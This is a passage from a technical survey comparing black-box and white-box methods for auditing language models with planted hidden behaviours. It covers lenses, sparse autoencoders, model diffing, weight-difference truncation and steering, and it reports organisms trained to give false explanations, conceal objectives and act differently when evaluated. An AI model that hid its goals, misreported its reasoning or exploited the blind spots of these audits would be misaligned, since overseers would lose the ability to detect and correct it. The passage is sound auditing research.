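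A third of the organisms learned only the answers. Another third learned to give the true reason after each answer. The rest learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. One of these might base its answer on whether logging is on, but give the system's access to tools as its reason. There are 20 organisms for each combination of question, depth and type of explanation.

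In every audit, GPT-5.1 received the organism's answers to ten random inputs and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the organism's answers to 90 other inputs, and the auditor's score was the share of correct predictions. Some auditors also had one extra source of information. To get an explanation by prompting alone, the team began the organism's reply with its actual answer and the word "because", and recorded the next ten tokens.

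The white-box tools fall into several families. Gradient attribution estimates how strongly each field influences the organism's preference for "yes" over "no", and relevance patching (RelP) is a refinement of it. The logit lens translates activations into words, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break them into labelled features, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another. The table gives average accuracy across all depths, with 90% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way:

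| Information given to the auditor | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus explanation obtained by prompting | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus simple gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
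| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the organisms explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. In this column, RelP scored 6.4 points higher than the auditor with ten answers but 2.4 points lower than the auditor who asked for an explanation. Because of the elicitation confounder, a study that made only the first comparison would have reported a clear benefit from access to internals.

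When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. False explanations misled the auditor that relied on them, and it scored slightly below the auditor with only ten answers. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column. When explanations were true, the auditor using circuit tracing scored about 2 points below the ten-answer auditor.

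Gradient attribution helped auditors identify the fields the organism used more than it helped them predict its answers. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each proposed rule by F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. But a rule also needs the right thresholds, and an auditor may know that price matters without knowing the limit. With trees of depth 4, RelP improved the F1 score by 22.7 points, but every auditor still predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly.

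### What the gradient methods measure

Zhong and colleagues explain the gap between tools by distinguishing information about the task from information about the decision. A model organism given a car advertisement represents the car's condition, colour and price whether or not its rule uses them. A tool that reports these representations describes the advertisement, which the auditor can already read. The auditor needs to know which of these facts affect the organism's answer.

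To test this explanation, the team used each tool's output to score every two-valued field in 80 car organisms. It then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the field's identity, and how much more came from whether the organism's rule used that field. For the logit lens, the field's identity accounted for 47% of the variation, and its role in the rule added only 2%. For RelP, identity accounted for 3% and role added 56%.

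One organism bought any used car and no new ones. RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition, but price scored almost as high. The logit lens mostly produced variants of "yes" in the later layers, which the auditor already knew from the organism's answer. A search of the SAE features for words related to cars found some about condition, but also many about brands and models, and did not show which mattered.

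The test is less conclusive for SAEs. The team scored each field by adding up the activations of features whose descriptions, written in advance by a language model, mentioned it. A feature that tracked the decision but had an unhelpful description would have added nothing to the relevant field's score. The labelled features did not help, but the activations may still have contained useful information.

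Better use of the existing tools might have produced larger gains, so the team had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. The agent tested 78 versions for about $600, but improved on RelP by only 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error. It tried SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals, but found no new kind of signal that helped.

Pando also suits gradient attribution unusually well. Every fact that could matter appears in the input under its own name, so the method has only a few candidates to rank. Gradient attribution would be harder to apply to an organism whose objective is to please reward models, since no single part of the prompt corresponds to that objective. Because Pando's rule affects every input, Pando does not test the strongest argument for white-box access, which concerns behaviour that random prompts rarely trigger.

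### The same rules in less damaged organisms

Some tools may have failed because of the training damage in the released Pando organisms. Wang and colleagues therefore used DPO to retrain 80 of the car organisms that had learned only answers, starting each from the original base model. They kept the decision rules and the 95% accuracy requirement, and adjusted the training settings until each organism met it. The new organisms were much closer to the base model.

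Wang and colleagues then repeated the audits with nine methods, running each audit five times because the results varied so much. On one organism of depth 3, five identical RelP audits produced accuracies from 47% to 87%. For each pair of organisms, they compared the change in a tool's accuracy with the changes in knowledge, chat quality, reasoning text and activation differences.

The relationship was strongest for the logit lens. After accounting for tree depth, changes in the four measures explained a further 25% of the variation in how much the lens's accuracy changed. Its accuracy tended to improve most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. For the auditor with only ten answers, the figure was 1%, which makes sense because that auditor never examined the organism. The relationship was weaker for circuit tracing and sometimes disappeared when the team left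 out a single organism.

These results weaken Pando's negative finding about the logit lens but do not overturn it. They show that the lens's performance varied with the organism's condition, but do not establish that it beats prompting on an undamaged organism. The evidence is also correlational, since retraining changed many things at once. Zhong and colleagues had tried to preserve the organisms by mixing general text into their training, and reported no significant benefit for the tools. But the organisms trained this way had even worse chat scores than the ordinary ones, so that experiment did not show how the tools would perform on undamaged organisms.

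In the retest, the released organisms with better knowledge and chat scores were also easier for almost every auditor, apparently because they tended to have simpler rules. Chat ability could not have helped one of these auditors, which saw only ten answers. Some trees are simpler than their depth suggests, because a test has no effect if both its branches lead to the same answer. Ten of the 20 trees of depth 2 reduced to a rule about a single field. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training an organism to follow them does less damage. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for the rule's real complexity, the correlations disappeared. Comparing two organisms with the same rule avoids this problem.

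### Adding tools to an auditor that can already ask questions

The Pando auditors could not choose their own questions, but Wang and colleagues let an AI auditor do so with their 163 clinical organisms. In each audit, the auditor began with ten of the organism's answers and had 15 turns to ask questions and write new medical cases. In some audits it could also use a white-box tool for two turns. A judge then scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

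Whether the tools helped depended on the bias. All three improved the average score for the race bias. One of them, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words. In one case it produced "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller" for a question about a dose. The auditor correctly reported underdosing, whereas without the tool it had described only unsound medical advice. The average score for that organism rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

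Honesty steering, a tool intended to make replies more truthful, reduced the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one audit, the steered organism invented a lithium prescription that was not in the case. The auditor suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent the whole audit pursuing it, and never tested the patient's age. The average score for that organism fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

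The pattern doesn't fit the argument that white-box tools help when a model won't explain itself. The organisms usually mentioned race in their written reasoning but rarely mentioned age, so the tools helped only with the bias that prompting already revealed. The prompting baseline could also have been stronger. Without tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, although its instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them.

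### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair test gives the black-box auditor every advantage except access to internals. The most obvious thing to match is the number of queries. With only three answers from the organism, RelP added about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, but its lead shrank as the number of answers grew. The black-box auditor should also be free to choose its queries. It could then change one field at a time and see whether the organism's answer changed, which would reveal much of what gradient attribution estimates. Zhong and colleagues used a similar method to establish which fields mattered, resampling each field 10,000 times. The benefit of gradient methods in Pando is therefore largely that they need fewer queries, which matters little if the auditor can easily make more.

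Behavioural and white-box auditors should also get equal computing time and researcher effort. Zhong and colleagues tested 18 versions of their auditors, including several ways of selecting SAE features, and reported the best from each family. Their method of asking for an explanation used one fixed opening and a limit of ten tokens, which can cut off a reason that involves three or four fields. A fair comparison would allow as much time for trying different questions as for adjusting white-box tools. It would also include auditors given both the organism's explanation and the tools. In Pando's main comparison, the auditors with white-box tools did not see the explanation, so the results do not show what a tool adds for someone who has already asked for an explanation.

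The same investigator should work with and without the tool, and the instructions should otherwise be the same. Otherwise, a better model or a more experienced person could produce the whole difference. Zhong and colleagues used identical language models throughout, but even identical investigators need repeated runs, because the RelP results varied so much on a single organism.

An investigator's prior knowledge can matter as much as the tool. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that had no access to internals but was given the information that the rule was a decision tree. It generated 200,000 candidate trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten answers, and predicted by a vote among the rest. The program scored 78.5% when explanations were false, compared with 78.7% for RelP, and 77.1% when there were no explanations, compared with 79.7% for RelP. Much of RelP's advantage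 over the ten-answer auditor could therefore come from better reasoning about the same answers, although RelP still identified the relevant fields more accurately than the program. The comparison is unfair to RelP because its auditor did not know that the rule was a tree, and a fair test would give that information to both or to neither.

Many white-box methods compare an organism with its base model. In those cases the black-box auditor should have the base model too, because otherwise an experiment cannot separate the value of seeing activations from the value of having something to compare the organism with. The black-box auditor could then send the same prompts to both models and look for differences in the replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach of this kind, in which a language model describes the differences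 in words, against a method that finds them using SAE features. The language-model method performed about as well and usually described the differences at a more abstract level.

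## Reading an organism's internals, alone and against its base model

Some white-box tools use only the organism, turning the activations it computes for a piece of text into words, labels or answers. Others first subtract the base model's activations or weights, so that the auditor sees mainly what fine-tuning changed. Subtraction has given better results, but it requires the base model, and the usual way of training organisms may exaggerate subtraction's effectiveness.

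### Turning activations into words

The blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It reuses the last step of the model's own computation. After the final layer, a model normalises the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector h from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

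lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

The output is a ranked list of tokens for one layer and one position in the text.

In a toy example without normalisation, a model's vectors have two numbers and its vocabulary has three words. The rows of W_U are (1.5, 0.5) for "submarine", (1, 0.5) for "tank" and (−1, 1) for "cake". The model has been trained to mention submarines in military conversations, and its middle-layer vector is (2, 1) while it reads about an army. The three logits are 3.5, 2.5 and −1, so the lens gives "submarine" 73%, "tank" 27% and "cake" less than 1%. Since the text does not mention submarines, an auditor might infer that the model links them with armies, then test this by asking it about infantry.

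The lens fails when a middle layer stores information in different coordinates from the last layer. If an earlier layer of the tiny model stored the same content as (−1, 2), the logits would be −0.5, 0 and 3, and the lens would give "cake" a probability of 93%. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens did not produce plausible predictions for two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, these differences in coordinates between layers make its output hard to interpret.

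The Jacobian lens adds a correction for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

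The lens then multiplies h by this matrix before the usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

In the tiny model, J_ℓ might turn (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), which would return "submarine" to the top of the list. If J_ℓ changed nothing, the formula would be the same as the logit lens. The method averages over many prompts because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever it was doing with the concept in that context.

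Because J_ℓ includes later positions, the list can contain words the model is inclined to say at some point, as well as the word it will say next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It produced "reward" and "bias" in one trained to appease the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

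Jacobian lens readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few mostly show the next token. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it could easily miss something like "reward-model sycophancy" as a whole.

### Features and written answers

A sparse autoencoder does not depend on the model's vocabulary, because it learns its own list of concepts. It is a small separate network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

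h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where most of the f's are zero.

Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they share. The auditor then runs the organism on a text and gets a list of active features with their labels.

Reading an organism with an autoencoder can fail because of the dictionary or the labels. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* points out that an autoencoder for a chat model has trouble finding features related to refusal if its training data came from a model without chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model could similarly lack any direction for a behaviour that fine-tuning added. Even if the dictionary contains the right direction, a feature that is active in military conversations and makes the organism talk about submarines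 might be labelled "warfare", from which the auditor would learn very little. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from autoencoders that they left them out of their main results, although one of the teams in Marks and colleagues' blind audit had used them successfully.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). The auditor records activations while the organism processes a text, then inserts them into the oracle's input alongside a question. In the paper's leading example, the organism plays the word game Taboo and has to make the user guess "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed the aim of the game and the secret word.

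The usual training recipe combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text before or after the activations. The main difficulty in interpreting an oracle's answers is that an oracle that can reconstruct the surrounding text, as the last task trains it to do, may answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. If the organism has just given the hints "it has a trunk" and "birds nest in it", anyone who read them would guess "tree", and an oracle that guessed it the same way would tell the auditor nothing that was not already in the conversation.

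An auditor can check for this by giving the same text and question to a language model without access to the activations. The auditor can also use text unrelated to the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues took the activations for their oracles from prompts that did not contain the trigger, so the oracles could not answer correctly just by reconstructing a conversation about submarines or cakes.

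### Information that is present but perhaps not used

When a lens or an oracle recovers information about the planted behaviour, it shows that the activations contain that information. Only an intervention can show that the organism uses it, because the organism might compute the information and never act on it. Pando's organisms, for example, represented a car's price whether or not their rule depended on price.

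The Jacobian lens comes closer than the other methods to showing that the model uses a direction, because it picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. But that effect is calculated for very small changes and averaged over 1,000 unrelated prompts. A direction could affect the output in most contexts but not affect the reply the auditor is trying to explain.

The investigator can also misinterpret an accurate readout. "Reward" and "bias" would fit both a model that exploits the errors of reward models and one that has only learned about them. Marks and colleagues' intermediate version was trained only on documents about the errors, and a lens might well have produced the same words for it as for the finished organism. "Secretly" and "trick" are also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens picks up a model's recognition of bugs in code and of suspicious search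 results, so these words could appear because the model recognises malicious code. Running the base model on the same code would show whether fine-tuning contributed to the readout.

Saying that the model has a goal is a much stronger claim. Marks and colleagues' definition of an objective requires consistent behaviour across many settings, and a list of words from one text is not evidence of that, even if the words are sinister.

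### Subtracting the base model

Most of what an organism computes while reading a web page is what its base model would also have computed. Model diffing tries to remove this shared part. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions j, they take the middle-layer vectors and average the difference:

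δ̄_j = average of (h_organism,j − h_base,j) over the 10,000 samples.

The samples cover many subjects, so differences that depend on the subject tend to cancel out in the average. The average keeps whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text. The first few positions generally carry more of this information than later ones.

The team uses Patchscopes to turn δ̄_j into words. They give a model a prompt that repeats each item, "tok₁ → tok₁, tok₂ → tok₂, ?", and insert δ̄_j, scaled by λ, into the model's activations at the last token. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted vector represents. The right value of λ varies, so a language model chooses it, and the team combines the results from several such prompts.

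For an organism with false beliefs about baking cakes, the resulting words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Irrelevant tokens can rank above relevant ones. With a model trained to love cats, an arrow copied from the prompt had 95% of the probability, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" ranked fifth, ninth and tenth. The team therefore scores a readout by the share of its top 20 tokens that a grading model considers relevant, regardless of their probabilities. At the best position, the average share was between 20% and 80%, depending on the model and the type of organism.

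Adding the same difference to the organism's activations while it writes, a form of steering, produces text that resembles the training data. When the team asked the steered cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these clues help an investigator. They used 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly bad advice, and six played Taboo. The last had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

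GPT-5 was the investigator in both conditions. In the white-box condition, it received the words from Patchscopes and the logit lens, along with steered and ordinary replies to 20 prompts. It could then question the organism and the base model in up to five exchanges. In the black-box condition, it received only the ordinary replies but had up to 50 exchanges with the two models. Another model graded each description of the training from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the grades from five runs.

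| Investigator | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The black-box investigator also had access to the base model, so that access cannot by itself explain the white-box investigator's advantage. Access to the activation differences also had the largest positive effect in a statistical model of the grades that included a second investigator (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and other graders.

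Activation differences usually pointed to the right subject, but fewer than a third of the descriptions got the details right. An investigator got a 2 for saying that a model had been trained on something about baking, and higher grades required particular false facts, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The benefit also depended on the organism. The black-box investigator did very well on the Taboo models because their replies included open admissions that they were playing the game.

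### Traces left by narrow training

Minder and colleagues argue that these organisms are unusually easy to read because of how researchers made them, so they do not present the 91% result as good news for auditing. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by favouring cakes whatever the input. When a company trains a chatbot on many tasks at once, the chatbot has no single topic to favour, so its activation differences may have no single subject.

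They tested this explanation by removing the bias. While an organism processed a text, they replaced only the part of its activations along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model. In all three models tested, this made the organism worse at predicting its own training documents. In two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, it also made the organism better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias were overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of web text got slightly worse, but replacing other directions did about as much harm, so that result is hard to interpret.

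The comparison directions were differences between the base model's own activations at two random positions in chat data. Random directions would have been less informative, since replacing one might have no effect simply because the model doesn't use it. Replacing the activation differences had almost no effect in the models other than Gemma. The experiment therefore shows that the bias helps an organism predict its training documents, but not that it produces the false claims about baking when a user asks for a recipe.

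If narrow data causes the traces, broader data should weaken them. The team kept 40,000 training documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one web sample for every ten documents made the traces substantially weaker. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5 on any organism. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned less of the false fact. This reduction in learning was smaller in the other two models, and some relevant words persisted in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

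Training on fewer documents also weakened the traces, but it again weakened the organism's belief in the false fact. This makes both experiments harder to interpret, since there should be less to find in an organism that has learned less. Szablewski and colleagues later matched expression rates across organisms and found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the organisms harder to read.

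Minder and colleagues also studied models with broader training. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. Models adapted to a specialist field had weaker traces than narrowly fine-tuned models, but the method could still partly detect these traces.

In another test, the team compared the fine-tuned organisms with versions of the same models from before any chat training. The difference now included everything the model had learned about being a chatbot, yet the investigator did about as well as before. This could suggest that the method is robust, which would help an auditor who doesn't have the exact model that the organism started from. The team instead concludes that a small amount of narrow training at the end can drown out all of chat training. An auditor could expect much weaker signals from a behaviour that a model had learned among thousands of others, so the 91% success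 rate doesn't indicate how often the method would detect such a behaviour.

### Comparing what the two models would say

The investigator in that experiment needed activations, but some of the same information reaches the models' outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, including those of tokens that a model almost never chooses. For a token v after a text s, the difference is

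Δ_v(s) = logit_organism(v | s) − logit_base(v | s).

Auditors run the organism and its base model on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 positions of 1,000 samples. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the organism. The result is the set of tokens that appear most often in these lists.

Suppose fine-tuning on cakes raises the probability of "cake" in unrelated text from one in a million to one in 10,000. An auditor reading the organism's replies would see about one extra "cake" every 10,000 tokens, and would probably think nothing of it. The hundredfold increase appears in the logits as a rise of about 4.6 at every position, which is easy to see. Kocher and colleagues need no access to activations or weights, although Charnock and colleagues' scheme would still class access to logits as grey-box.

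Kocher and colleagues used the same kind of organisms, investigator and grading as Minder and colleagues, and mixed the training data with different amounts of ordinary text, up to two parts for each part of training data. Their method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every ratio, and the investigator got better grades with it. The advantage of activation differences over chatting therefore doesn't show that an auditor needs activations. Much of it may come from measuring small changes directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a reply.

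The team also tried the Llama 3.3 70B replication of Marks and colleagues' organism, which had been trained to hide its objective. The top words related to at least a third of the 52 reward-model errors. "Chocolate" matched the error about recipes, and "atomic" and "aluminum" matched one about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. Several of the top tokens were versions of "AI", which fits the overall theme. Words for colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the held-out errors is that reward models favour Spanish replies that name a colour.

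These matches are easier to see for someone who already has the list of errors. "Kotlin", a programming language, relates to an error about nullable types in Kotlin code, but nobody could work out the error from the name. Some words will also match by chance, because the errors cover 52 subjects, from poetry to population figures. An auditor who did not know the errors would still have got a useful list of subjects to ask about.

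An investigator can also compare two models using only their written replies. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that sends prompts of its own choosing to both models, up to five samples at a time over at most ten turns. It is told to assume that the models are identical and to report a difference only on strong evidence. When the models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

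Google DeepMind tested the agent on models with hidden instructions that applied only in certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent often identified both the behaviour and its trigger, but it was better at finding the behaviour. Having a second model to compare helped most with subtle changes. In one test, a model changed the indentation of its Python code if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, but it didn't identify the trigger. An auditor that saw only the altered model reported instead that its stories reused the same few names, which was probably true but unrelated to the change.

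The agent did worse on a fine-tuned organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent reported several differences from the base model, and those that the team checked seemed real. The organism wrote shorter replies with little formatting, and it no longer mentioned being an AI when discussing emergencies. The agent never mentioned the user's gender in any of its reports. The team attributes this to the organism, because training had changed it in more obvious ways than the intended one.

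That explanation is plausible, but it also describes a limit of the method. A comparison finds the differences that stand out most, and the planted behaviour may not be among them. Comparisons of activations and logits have the same limit. One of the patterns that Kocher and colleagues extracted from an organism with false beliefs about baking and programming was a group of fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of its training documents.

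### Reducing the weight difference to one direction

An auditor can also subtract the base model's weights from the organism's, but the result is large tables of numbers that nobody can read. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simplifies the difference and then questions the resulting model.

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple parts in order of strength. For the difference ΔW between an organism's weight matrix and its base model's,

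ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

Each part responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u, and σ is its strength. Truncation keeps only the first part, so the new weight matrix is

W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

How much this discards depends on how quickly the strengths fall. A common measure of this is the stable rank, the sum of all the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. If the strengths are 10, 5 and 2, the stable rank is 129/100, or about 1.3, and the first part accounts for 78% of that sum. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a more detailed post on the method, reports stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 for an AuditBench organism.

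The post proposes that the strongest part of each matrix holds the planted behaviour and the weaker parts hold the later training not to confess. If so, removing the weaker parts would leave a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it. The post tests this by truncating all 56 AuditBench organisms in this way and giving each one 15 prompts that invite it to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 then read the replies and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, as in the original benchmark.

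One organism praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats other users normally. When asked to confess, the full model gave a vague answer about sometimes hedging too much. The truncated model described a tendency to agree with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested that a user could expose this by posing as an AI researcher.

The success rate was 85–98% for organisms trained on synthetic documents but only 18–38% for those trained on example conversations, where ordinary prompting achieves about 40%. The average across all organisms was higher than that of any tool in the original benchmark, though those tools did not use the base model.

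The large gap probably reflects what the organisms could report about their own behaviour before they were trained not to confess. At that stage, the ones trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the ones trained on conversations 10.5% of the time. The documents describe the behaviour in words, whereas the conversations only demonstrate it. At best, truncation undoes the training against confession, and it cannot give a model a self-description it never learned. The final evidence is also a confession, so the method uses white-box access to elicit a statement from the organism, and the auditor never reads the behaviour from the weights.

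The post says that its explanation remains unverified and that nothing in the theory of training predicts such a neat separation. Keeping the second part instead of the first would test the explanation. If it is right, the resulting model should be reticent but not show the behaviour. Shrinking the whole difference by the same amount would show whether the direction matters, because a weaker adapter might reduce the organism's reticence just as well.

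AuditBench also suits the method, since each organism has one planted behaviour and its weight changes come from a low-rank adapter. The post reports a test of truncation on an organism with the 52 reward-model errors, whose weight differences have much higher stable ranks. The investigator had ten guesses, which could have covered ten errors. With one part per matrix, it identified none and did not mention reward models. With two parts it identified three, and with three parts it again identified three and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

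The ICML paper also tests adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between two models' logits during generation so that words the organism would hardly ever produce become likely enough to appear. Using only logits, without access to the weights, it matched the results of truncation. A logit-only method likewise did about as well as one based on activation differences.

### Without a base model

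All of these comparisons require the auditor to have a suitable second model. Researchers always have one for their own organisms, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model. They ran activation oracles and the logit lens with and without subtraction, and subtraction did better wherever scores rose above the level expected from noise. Without subtraction, the results were often poor even on small models with simple, harmless behaviours.

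Without the base model, the auditor loses a way to tell a planted behaviour from everything else in a readout. If the lens shows "submarine" while an organism reads about a navy, the association may come from fine-tuning, or it may be one that any model would make. Subtracting the base model settles the question in one step. Otherwise, the auditor has to judge from experience which associations are unusual, and will tend to overlook the ones that seem natural.

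Another model can sometimes replace a missing base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding still works if the reference is a model with a safety prompt. A developer could also use its own previous release. But subtraction cancels whatever the two models share, so the comparison would miss any flattery already present in the previous release. An auditor who found no difference could conclude only that the behaviour had not changed between the two releases.

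Another way to use access to the weights is to fine-tune a model on a suspected behaviour and see how readily it learns, as Kane and colleagues do. They train between 3% and 25% of the parameters, because training too many erases the gap between models that have the behaviour and models that don't. They have also applied the method to behaviours nobody planted, including the apparent distress that Gemma 3 27B shows after several turns of some conversations. The auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour from the start, whereas a comparison with the base model can reveal a behaviour nobody thought to look for.

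## Testing an internal finding by intervention

Model B, the hypothetical organism from earlier, drops its safety warnings when the system prompt says that interactions reach the user unfiltered. An auditor who knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger might compare the organism with its base model and find a direction in the residual stream, which a lens translates into words such as "unreviewed" and "skip". The auditor then has a correlation and a guess. The guess becomes a causal hypothesis once the auditor uses it to make a falsifiable prediction about the organism's replies. Here the prediction is that adding the direction on ordinary prompts will make the warnings disappear, and that removing it when the system prompt mentions unfiltered replies will bring them back.

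The auditor should write down the prediction and how to score it before reading any of the altered model's replies. These are often strange, and anyone who reads enough of them will find some pattern.

A clear internal readout is a poor guide to how well an intervention will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built directions for 50 behaviours from positive and negative examples, and measured how far each direction separated the two. This separation had no meaningful relationship with how well the direction changed the model's behaviour.

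### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering changes the vector h at some layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. Vectors differ in length between layers and between models, so the same α can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures the push relative to the length of the vector itself:

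h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂,

where v̂ is v rescaled to a length of 1. With α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the vector it alters.

Ablation removes whatever part of the vector lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂.

If h is (3, 1) and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v̂ is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 times v̂ from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v̂. Setting the component to zero can itself be a large disturbance if its value is normally well above zero. Auditors who have the base model can instead replace the component with the base model's value on the same text, as Minder and colleagues did in their experiment on the organisms' overfitting.

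Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. If an organism has two routes to the same behaviour, steering along the direction could produce the behaviour even though ablating the direction doesn't remove it, because the other route remains.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes using steering on a planted behaviour of roughly this kind. The researchers trained an organism to write Python type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector suppressed the organism's awareness of being evaluated and made it act as if it were deployed. The researchers could check that steering had produced the right behaviour because type hints are easy to count and they knew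 what the organism was supposed to do in each setting.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. Inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated made some forms of misaligned behaviour modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. There is no known ground truth for Claude Opus 4.6 to check this result against. The model may behave this way whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, or steering may have made it behave worse than it ever would by itself.

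### Four conditions

The auditor of model B can make some headway on that question with a second model and a second direction. They take 200 prompts that involve an obvious danger and do not contain the trigger. Without steering, both the organism and its base model leave out the warning in about 2% of replies. The auditor then steers each model with the direction they found and, separately, with a random direction of the same length. The table gives five invented sets of results, as the share of replies without a warning:

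| Organism, real direction | Organism, random direction | Base model, real direction | Base model, random direction | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 4% | 2% | Fine-tuning tied this direction to the missing warnings |
| 70% | 3% | 68% | 2% | The direction suppresses warnings in either model |
| 70% | 64% | 66% | 61% | Any push this large disrupts warnings |
| 70% | 62% | 4% | 3% | Fine-tuning made the organism's warnings fragile |
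| 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% | No effect at this layer and strength |

An auditor who steered only the organism, and used only the real direction, would see 70% in four of the five rows and would probably report a hidden behaviour each time.

If steering with the real direction suppresses warnings in both models, the direction may represent something like a general tendency to be brief. Steering has then created the behaviour in a base model that was never trained to have it, and may have done the same in the organism. But fine-tuning might still have taught the organism to activate the direction when the text contains "unfiltered", without changing the direction's effect. Steering can't test this, because the auditor supplies the activation. The auditor can instead measure how active the direction is in each model on unaltered text that contains the trigger, and then ablate it in the organism to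 see whether the warnings return.

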